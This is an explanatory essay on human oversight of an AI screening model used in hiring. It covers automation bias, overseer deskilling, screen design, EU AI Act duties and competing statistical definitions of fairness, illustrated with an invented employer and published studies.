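At about four in the morning on 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also could not directly read the cooling water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from another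 tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission recognised that the plant had systemic problems, but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The plant's managers had known about trouble with the blocked pipe for weeks and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

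The operators could not have prevented the valve from jamming, and their instruments misled them about the water. But they did switch off the pumps, as Elish acknowledges, so they were not blameless. She argues that the public story focused on them and overlooked the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had the causal power to make things worse but lacked the epistemic access to know they were doing so.

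Operators are not blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. Its technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas she expects moral crumple zones to form immediately after a widely reported accident.

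The employer can reduce the risk of unfair blame by recording, before anything goes wrong, who chose the model, who set the hours and what each overseer could see and change. If an applicant complains about a rejection that a recruiter approved in the 72 seconds allotted, the person who set that time limit should have to answer for it.

### One overseer or several

Recruiters are the obvious people to review individual applications, because they can judge whether a three-year absence from work matters for a particular job. They are less likely to notice that the model's scores have drifted. A technical specialist could find the drift but might not know whether it makes decisions unfair. Someone from outside the hiring team would have fewer conflicting duties than a recruiter with posts to fill, but would know less about the posts. For a model that affects hundreds of people a month, a team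 is usually better than a single overseer.

A weakness of teams is that each member may rely on the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful recruiter catches 80 of 100 wrongful rejections. A second recruiter who is just as careful and works independently would catch 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four. But if each relies on the other and catches only half of the errors she sees, they miss 25, which is more than the 20 that one careful recruiter would miss alone. Even two careful recruiters may miss more than four, because the second is likely to miss the same errors as the first.

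Overseers can also work against each other. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to take control. One pulled back on his control stick while the other pushed forward. As Elish recounts, neither knew what the other was doing, and the controls gave no physical sign of it. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. This failure of coordination happened in an emergency and is not evidence that reviewers in an office leave work to each other, but both problems are worse when nobody is sure who is doing what.

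The simplest precaution is to give people different questions, as the employer does by having recruiters read files and the analyst compare totals. Where two people must judge the same file, the second should record her view before seeing the first person's. One named person should decide whether the batch goes out. Sharing the work does not halve each overseer's responsibility. According to Sterz and colleagues, if both overseers could have prevented a harm, both are morally responsible for it, though they caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

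### Whether overseers lose their skill

An employer may choose a recruiter for her judgement and then have a model assess most of the candidates. Some of the most direct evidence on how this could affect her ability comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

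Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

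But the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which may partly reflect an unusually good first period there. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

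Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although the gap could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The study also cannot show whether the doctors had become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, or whether the later patients had fewer adenomas.

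Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the reason. He and his colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and focused when they work without AI. That could happen within three months to a doctor who can still recognise an adenoma well. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points to contrary evidence, describing a study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials to settle the matter.

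The risk is plausible enough to justify a precaution that takes little time. Pilots are encouraged to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The employer could ask recruiters to assess 50 random applications a month without seeing the model's output, which would take about four hours. This would also show where they and the model disagree. It might not be enough, though, because the Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell.

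### Making the job sustainable

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading, in four groups of three, to find out what overseeing an AI system feels like. The researchers gave them 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. One said the layout had made them return to "old habits of grading exams".

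How people saw their task also affected how they felt. A participant who looked for undeserved full marks felt bad about taking points from students, while one who tried to save students from failing because of an AI error had a better time. Recruiters might likewise prefer looking for good applicants the model rejected to looking for weak ones it recommended. The employer needs some of both kinds of check, so it should not let recruiters' preferences alone decide what they check.

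Faas and colleagues combined these experiences with SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. For the employer, this would mean telling recruiters exactly what they are responsible for, varying the files they see, reporting back on what their overrides changed and giving them time to discuss hard cases with colleagues. These ideas are reasonable but have had little direct testing. The participants were aged 20 to 32 and did the task only once, and the researchers did not measure whether any of the proposed designs would help people catch more errors. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to understand the cases, or override sound outputs just to feel needed.

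Some of the participants' ideas would conflict with an employer's other duties. Two groups designed a screen with no button to accept or reject individual tests, so that they would not mark everything again. An employer that wants to meet the ICO's draft standard for meaningful involvement cannot drop these individual decisions. It would have to make the work bearable in other ways, such as shorter sessions and more reviewers, which would again require the 83 hours.

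## Giving overseers information that helps them notice errors

A recruiter with enough time and authority can still approve a wrongful rejection if she lacks the information to see that it is wrong. Suppose an applicant to the invented employer says in her covering letter that she stopped work in March 2023 to take parental leave. The model lists her in its summary as dismissed that month, scores her 34 and recommends rejection. The recruiter can tell that something is wrong from the mismatch between the letter and the summary.

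### Following one cue to a decision

Overseers can notice an error only if they can see the information that reveals it. If the screening software imports CVs but not covering letters, the recruiter never sees any explanation an applicant gives in the letter, and even a more careful recruiter would make the same mistake.

She then has to notice it. The letter may be open in a second window, while the first shows a score of 34 in large red type at the top. She reads the score, skims the letter for spelling and enthusiasm, and misses the sentence about leave.

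Finally, she has to interpret it correctly. If she sees both versions and concludes that the applicant is hiding a dismissal, or that the model drew on a reference from the former employer, the cue will have made her more confident in the wrong decision.

The analyst can fail at the same points. The software may not record career breaks, she may miss the gap between 30% and 20% in a report with forty other figures, or she may see it and put it down to chance. The employer needs to know which step failed, because training cannot supply missing information, and more information won't help someone who misreads what she already has.

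### Trusting the model too much or too little

Automation bias can cause errors at the second and third steps. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the usual distinction between errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (missing problems that the aid did not flag). A recruiter makes an error of commission if she rejects the applicant because the model recommended rejection. She makes an error of omission if the software marks files with unclear dates and she checks only those, so she misses the misread file, which has no mark.

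Overseers can also trust an AI too little. People often stop using an aid after too many false alarms, and some trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The same person can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions, yet accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe.

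A calculation illustrates Green's point that people struggle to pick out the mistakes of a system that predicts better than they do. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Suppose the same figures hold for the model and a recruiter, that each file has one correct answer (reject or put forward), and that their errors are independent. They would disagree on 26 files in every 100, and the model would be right on 18 of those. If the recruiter overrode the model whenever they disagreed, 69% of her overrides would be wrong.

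Now suppose the model is right in only 60% of files that mention parental leave, while the recruiter is still right in 80%. They would disagree on 44 in every 100 of these files, and she would be right in 32 of those 44. Telling her to be more sceptical in general would make her worse at judging ordinary files, so it would be much more useful to tell her which kinds of file the model handles badly.

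### How often people follow wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants attempted seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers secretly set to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed its answer 79.8% of the time when they consulted it and it was wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people without it, although roughly half of its answers were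 wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning about the problem. They contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem you are still working on. But the figures show only that people followed wrong answers, which someone who thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would also have done. Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, probably often when they were stuck. Nobody had given them the job of checking it, so a recruiter who has that job might do better.

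In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy among people with the chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%, but did not reliably change how well they distinguished good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned a small payment for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. The employer could give recruiters quick feedback on misread dates, but it will rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

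People may copy an AI's unfair preferences as well as its wrong answers. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. Since 90% was the highest rate, people may usually have followed the AI less often.

### A trial in which half the doctors judged first

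A common remedy is to ask people for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants were told that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. The researchers edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. Half the participants saw each recommendation before judging, while the others judged first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

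Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, people who judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so chance could explain a gap of this size in a single block. Chance could also have hidden a modest benefit.

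In the group that judged first, people's unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last three blocks, they were more accurate than the answers people gave after seeing the recommendation, so participants often gave up a right answer. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made them doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes, although in the last block the picture of each heartbeat came from a different recording than the sound.

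The trial has limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without a patient to examine, and the system got worse much faster than most real systems would. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, accurately reports that judging first failed here and adds that he would not expect credit officers or claims assessors to do better. He may be right, but heart sounds are difficult to classify, whereas a claims assessor can often look up the fact she needs.

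### Why awareness of bias is not enough

Many of these participants did not notice that anything had changed, so knowing about automation bias might not have helped them. Yet Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty does not address the causes of the bias.

Those causes include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability, the social environment and the way the screen presents information. A provider controls the screen and the instructions. The organisation that uses the system controls most of the rest, but Article 26, which lists its duties, does not mention automation bias. A provider could therefore put a paragraph about the bias in its manual while the employer gives recruiters 72 seconds per file, which leaves them aware of the bias but without time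 to do anything about it.

The duty is also hard to enforce. A single wrong approval does not show that someone relied too much on the machine, because anyone can make a mistake. A court would need evidence of a pattern of decisions, and often agreement on what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from experts who examine records of how people worked, such as the time spent on each decision.

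Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading Article 14 in light of its demand that oversight be effective, so that providers would have to reduce automation bias and not just mention it. They also think it plausible that Article 26 obliges deployers to tackle the causes they control. Under their proposal, technical standards would refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on trusting it too little. They warn that measures aimed only at automation bias could lead overseers to override sound outputs.

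This reading goes beyond the law's wording, and the research that the standards would refer to is unsettled. A standard written a few years ago might well have recommended judging first. But their main point holds even if the legal argument fails, because a recruiter who never receives the covering letter cannot correct the mistake by being aware of her own biases.

### Choosing what the overseer sees

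The employer can change the recruiter's screen in several ways. Each suits some kinds of error and can make others worse.

| Design choice | Helps when | Backfires when |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | The recruiter knows something the model does not, and someone looks into disagreements | She gives up a sound view when she sees the score, or defends a hasty one |
| Uncertainty display | The stated uncertainty is higher for files that the model more often gets wrong | The model has misread the file and is confident anyway |
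| Explanation | She can check it faster than she could judge the file herself | It sounds plausible but she has no way to check it |
| Evidence for and against | Both sides point to facts in the application | A weak argument looks as strong as a good one |
| Warnings | They are rare and name the suspected fault | Most are false alarms, or she stops checking files without one |
| Independent context | The original documents contain something the model missed | She can learn no more from them than the model did |

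There is only weak evidence that explanations, though popular, help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

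An explanation's usefulness depends largely on whether the overseer can check it. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier findings that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A recruiter can check "Job ended in March 2023, see page 2 of the CV" in a few seconds, but has nothing to look up for "Low expected commitment". *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that explanations raised trust in correct and incorrect suggestions alike, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. For the misread application, a link to the sentence about parental leave would probably help the recruiter notice the error more than a paragraph of reasons would.

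The same review reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording. The 96% figure in the heart-sound trial described past performance, which was little help to participants once the system had begun to fail. The employer should therefore give recruiters the model's recent error rate on similar files at the company, if it has checked enough of them to calculate one.

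Showing people alternatives had mixed results in two experiments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its full output, but seemed to do so less when they saw two outputs with contrasting judgements. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people on the 46 questions it got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. A list of two answers may prompt less scrutiny than two opposing arguments.

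In the second of these experiments, other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. This avoided the lopsided result, but these participants were only about as accurate as people with no help. Hiding the model's answer can prevent copying, but people still need information that the model lacks. The recruiter has such information if she has read the letter and the model was not given it.

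A warning system can catch most of a model's errors and still give mostly false warnings. Suppose the model misreads ten of the month's 1,000 applications, and the system flags eight of these along with 92 that the model read correctly. Only 8% of the warnings would be correct, and recruiters would soon learn to dismiss them. Participants in the interview study *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* had a similar worry about AI in healthcare. One did not want it if it "clutters my 'hot list' with junk". The participants were more interested in AI that checks in the background for errors in people's own reviews.

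The effects may also change with use. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his own research relied more over time on assistance that gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. A screen that works well in a one-day trial may therefore work less well after six months.

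The employer could combine several of these ideas by starting with a factual question. The recruiter would read the application and record why the last job ended. The software would then show the model's answer to the same question, with a link to the source, and send any disagreement to a colleague who had not yet seen the score. A careful reader can usually tell whether somebody took parental leave, so the recruiter has less reason to doubt herself than a doctor listening to an ambiguous heart sound. The studies above did not test this combination, so the employer would have to test it before relying on it.

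### What moral judgement needs

Suppose the recruiter catches the error and corrects the dismissal to parental leave. The model now scores the applicant 41, still below the cut-off, because people in its data who took long breaks were slightly more likely to leave their next job. That prediction may be accurate. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness in the overseer's work, and for this one the recruiter needs information that no accuracy figure contains:

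- **Who is affected.** This includes the applicant, the person who would otherwise get the interview, and everyone else whose career break lowers their score.
- **What they have said.** The applicant may have explained the break, or objected to the way the employer treats it, and the recruiter should be able to read this in her own words.
- **What a mistake would cost them.** A wrongful rejection could cost the applicant a job, while an unnecessary interview might cost the employer an hour.
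- **Whether anyone can undo it.** The employer can reopen a file while the post is vacant, but an apology after someone else has started work gives the applicant very little.

These facts change how much a given error rate matters. If the model is wrong about 10% of the 740 applicants it would turn down, 74 people are affected. That may be tolerable if they only move down a list that a recruiter will read to the end, but it is much harder to accept if all 74 receive a final rejection. *Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* suggests questions for doctors that the recruiter could also ask, including whether the case falls within the model's intended use, whether important information is missing, and whether the output should change the decision at all.

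Extra personal information can also mislead. A moving letter may win sympathy that a plain one with the same facts would not. An applicant may leave a gap unexplained because she was ill and does not want to discuss it. The employer should give everyone the same chance to explain a break and tell recruiters not to count silence against anyone. It should also leave out details that have no bearing on the decision, such as photographs.

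The analyst also needs context for her totals. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats a group's selection rate as fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails the test. But if there are only ten candidates of each sex, the tool has selected three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would close the gap. An overseer might reasonably find the process fair, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold would not bind her, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

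The invented employer's figures of 20% and 30% give a ratio of 67%, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. To judge whether the gap is unfair, the analyst would still need to know why people took their breaks, whether the jobs require recent experience, and whether most of the people losing out are women who had cared for children.

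## Turning ethical principles into decision criteria

The invented employer promises in its AI policy to treat applicants fairly. The analyst who found a gap between the two groups and the recruiter whose applicant still scores 41 because of her parental leave both agree with this promise, but neither can work out from it whether to step in. They need a decision criterion, a stated test for when a principle requires an overseer to intervene.

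### Why "be fair" is not enough

One problem is that the principle is vague. Fairness could require the employer to ignore career breaks, to make allowances for them, or to recommend equal shares of both groups. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can sincerely interpret them in conflicting ways. A more precise definition would help, because the recruiter and the analyst would at least be applying the same idea.

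Principles can also conflict, however precisely the employer defines them. Suppose it has promised to respect applicants' privacy as well. To treat a career break fairly, a recruiter may want to know whether the applicant was ill, but asking would intrude on something she may prefer to keep private. The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp treats principles as firm obligations that give way only when they conflict with other obligations. Someone therefore has to decide which obligation gives way here, and how much of it the employer can still honour.

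The people writing the policy will not foresee every case. For example, an applicant may have spent three years abroad caring for her brother while also keeping the accounts of his shop, and it is unclear whether this counts as a career break. *Principlism, uncodifiability and the problem of specification* defends a stronger claim, the "uncodifiability thesis", that nobody can fully set out how moral properties depend on other facts. The employer can know that its own list of cases will be incomplete without settling whether this thesis is true.

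Reasonable people also rank principles differently. Two recruiters may share a definition of fairness, know all the facts and still disagree about whether it matters more than privacy. Mittelstadt notes that there is no universally accepted ranking to settle such disagreements. The employer has to give someone the authority to decide and require that person to explain the decision.

These problems need different solutions. An employer that mistakes a disagreement about priorities for vague wording may keep rewriting its definition of fairness without resolving the disagreement.

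### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI. Many had converged on principles much like those of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt argues that this resemblance is misleading, because AI development lacks four things that help doctors put such principles into practice.

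Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and professional codes require doctors to promote their patients' interests. Private developers have no equivalent duty to the people their systems affect, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Over their long professional history, doctors have also revised their standards after terrible failures. For example, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many professions and have no comparable shared account of good conduct.

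Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors rarely have to apply a principle directly to a patient, because ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases have already established what it means in practice. Finally, medicine has ways to hold people accountable. A negligent doctor may face a malpractice claim or lose her licence, whereas a software engineer expelled by his professional body can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture.

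One reply is that principles are useful even when they are vague. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that principles give developers a common vocabulary and can change what a profession values. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors check a system against the organisation's declared principles before release. Mittelstadt could accept both points, since audits are one of the mechanisms he wants organisations to add.

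Another reply is that overseers often work in fields that already have norms. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) links the reliance on AI principles to the idea that AI is a separate moral territory that needs new principles developed from the ground up. In hiring, a recruiter can instead start from discrimination law and her colleagues' experience of people returning to work. But she works for the employer, not the applicants, so Mittelstadt's worry about conflicting aims applies to her too.

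In 2019, Mittelstadt wrote that no unified regulatory framework for AI existed. The EU has since passed the AI Act, but even once its postponed duties take effect, it will not require employers to put applicants' interests first.

These replies do not refute the point in his argument that matters most for the employer, which is that each step from a principle to a practical requirement involves a new moral decision. Agreement on the principle does not justify the later steps. For example, even if everyone at the company supports fairness, that is no reason to accept any particular way of measuring it.

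### One shortlist and three measures of fairness

Suppose the provider retrains the model, and the employer examines a month of results. In these new invented figures, group A is the 600 applicants without a career break, 300 of whom are suited to the job. Group B is the 400 applicants with a career break, 120 of whom are suited. In each group, the model shortlists 80% of the suited applicants and 20% of the unsuited applicants.

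| | Group A (no career break) | Group B (career break) |
|---|---|---|
| Suited people shortlisted | 240 of 300 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Unsuited people shortlisted | 60 of 300 (20%) | 56 of 280 (20%) |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants shortlisted) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |
| Reliability (share of the shortlist that is suited) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 96 of 152 (63%) |

The model has the same error rates in both groups, rejecting 20% of suited people and shortlisting 20% of unsuited people. But the selection rates differ by 12 percentage points. The lower rate is 76% of the higher, so the model would fail the 80% test that the provider used in Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example. The shortlist is also less reliable for people with career breaks, since 37% of those shortlisted are unsuited, compared with 20% of shortlisted people without a break.

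The provider could call this model fair and an applicant could call it unfair, and both would be right if they were using different measures. The employer cannot fix this by telling the provider to satisfy all three measures.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short identity. Four quantities describe how the model treats a group:

- *p* is the share of the group that is suited.
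- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unsuited people whom the model shortlists.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of suited people whom it passes over.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of shortlisted people who are suited (called reliability above).

The identity is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting the people on the shortlist. In a group of *N* applicants, the model shortlists *pN*(1 − FNR) suited people and (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR unsuited people. Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio of unsuited to suited people on the shortlist, which also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the identity.

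In the example, FPR and FNR are both 0.2 for each group, but *p* is 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Group A's shortlist therefore has three unsuited people for every 12 suited people, while group B's has seven. If the groups differ in *p* and some unsuited people get through, the shortlists cannot be equally reliable when the error rates are equal.

The selection rates differ for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is *p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR, which here equals 0.2 + 0.6*p*. This gives 50% for group A and 38% for group B. The rates could match only if both groups had the same share of suited people, or if the model were equally likely to shortlist suited and unsuited people.

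Chouldechova worked this out to explain a dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool at issue in the *Loomis* case. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, answered that defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Both were right by the measure they used. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

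The identity does not show that the inequality was acceptable or that courts should have used the tool. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### What each measure protects

Equal error rates appeal to people who think fairness means treating equally able people alike. Under this criterion, a suited applicant has an 80% chance of reaching the shortlist whether or not she took time off. This protects her well if the employer is right about who is suited.

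Equal selection rates make more sense to someone who doubts that judgement, or thinks opportunities should reach both groups in proportion to their size. People with career breaks may seem less suited partly because earlier employers refused to train or promote them. Chouldechova considers this measure well suited to employment and university admissions, where the law or an organisation's policy may call for equal proportions across racial, gender or geographical groups. People with career breaks are not such a group, but if most of them are women, the measure could matter for the same reason.

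Equal reliability matters to someone who thinks a place on the shortlist should count equally for everyone on it. A hiring manager might notice that shortlisted people with career breaks are more often unsuited and start to discount all of them, which would be unfair to the 96 who are suited.

In this example, improving group B's result on either of the last two measures would worsen its result on the other. To shortlist half of group B, the employer would have to add 48 people. Only 120 people in the group are suited, so at least 80 of the 200 shortlisted would be unsuited, and reliability could not exceed 60%. To raise reliability to 80% while keeping the same 96 suited people, the model would have to cut the number of unsuited people from 56 to 24. Group B's selection rate would then fall to 30%, further below group A's.

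The figures also depend on who decided which applicants were suited. Suppose managers treated continuous employment as a sign of suitability, and so wrongly listed 40 suited people from group B as unsuited. The group would really have 160 suited people. If the model shortlisted those 40 at the same 20% rate as everyone else on the unsuited list, it would have picked eight of them, bringing the total to 104 of the 160. The true rate would be 65%, not 80%, and the apparently equal error rates would have hidden the unfairness.

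For this employer, an equal chance for suited people seems the best main test, because passing them over is the most serious harm the model does. But somebody must check the definition of suitability, and the analyst should keep watching the selection rates in case that definition is wrong. An employer with good evidence that its judgements of suitability were biased would have a stronger case for equal selection rates.

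### Writing the criterion

In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson offered a method for turning a principle into a rule. Specifying a norm means adding detail about who it covers, what it requires and in what circumstances, until it can guide a decision. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of specifying justice as a rule against using ethnicity or gender to decide who gets access to resources.

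The employer might start with "be fair" and narrow it to "do not disadvantage people for having taken a career break". That doesn't settle what to do when a job needs recent experience. A narrower version would let the break count against an applicant only if the advertisement listed recent experience as essential and a new starter could not regain it within four weeks of training. The employer needs a reason for each addition. For example, it might choose four weeks because it already gives new staff that much training.

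Richardson presented specification as an alternative to deducing answers from principles or balancing principles against each other. Critics reply that people still balance principles when they choose between specifications, and this seems right. An employer who chooses a four-week limit over an eight-week one is balancing an applicant's interest in the job against the cost of training her. Doing this in advance still helps, because the employer can discuss the limit openly before anyone knows whose application depends on it.

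A complete criterion for the screening model could look like this:

| Step | What the employer writes |
|---|---|
| Name the value and who bears the harm | Suited people should have the same chance of an interview whether or not they took a career break. The main harm falls on suited applicants whom the model passes over. |
| Specify the norm | For single files, recruiters must not treat a break as a reason to reject, nor a prediction that people who took breaks tend to leave. For totals, the model must shortlist suited people from both groups at the same rate. |
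| Set a threshold | The analyst holds the batch if the two rates differ by more than five percentage points over three months, or by more than ten in one month. |
| List exceptions | A break may count if the advertisement listed recent experience as essential and four weeks of training could not restore it. |
| Record reasons | The head of recruitment writes down why she preferred this measure to the other two, what it costs and who disagreed. |
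| Set a review date | She reviews the criterion after six months, or earlier if the provider changes the model. |

The recruiter can now apply this criterion to the applicant who scored 41. Her low score comes from a prediction that people who took long breaks tend to leave, and the employer has decided that this prediction is not a reason to reject her.

Before adopting the criterion, the head of recruitment should check whether she can defend the trade-off it makes. Sanderson and colleagues summarise six conditions from bioethics for letting one principle override another:

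- There is a stronger justification for the principle that wins.
- Overriding the other principle has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
- No alternative is morally preferable.
- The decision infringes the other principle as little as possible.
- It keeps the bad effects to a minimum.
- It treats everyone affected impartially.

The condition about alternatives is the hardest for the employer to meet. It could make the selection rates equal by interviewing 48 more people with career breaks, without taking places from anyone else. At an hour each, the interviews would take 48 hours a month, and at most 24 of those people would be suited. The employer might reasonably decline, but it should show that it considered the option. It can also limit the harm by having recruiters read the 548 applications that the model would turn down, which include 84 from suited people.

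Teams that apply the six conditions will not all reach the same answer, though each could give serious reasons for its choice. As Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, one team may justify its choice by the total benefit to everyone affected, while another gives priority to whoever is worst off. The first might fill the shortlist with the people most likely to be suited, while the second might favour people whose careers had suffered most.

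It therefore matters who decides. The head of recruitment should not be the only judge of a rule that makes her job easier. For AI in defence, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose that an independent board with members from several interested groups interpret the principles and specify criteria. A small employer may not be able to set up a board, but it can ask people who have taken career breaks to comment on the draft.

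### What the threshold allows

The five-point limit is partly a moral choice. With 120 suited people in group B each month, a five-point gap means that about six fewer of them reach the shortlist than would at group A's rate. The employer would accept that shortfall before it has to act, and the head of recruitment should be willing to explain this to the people affected.

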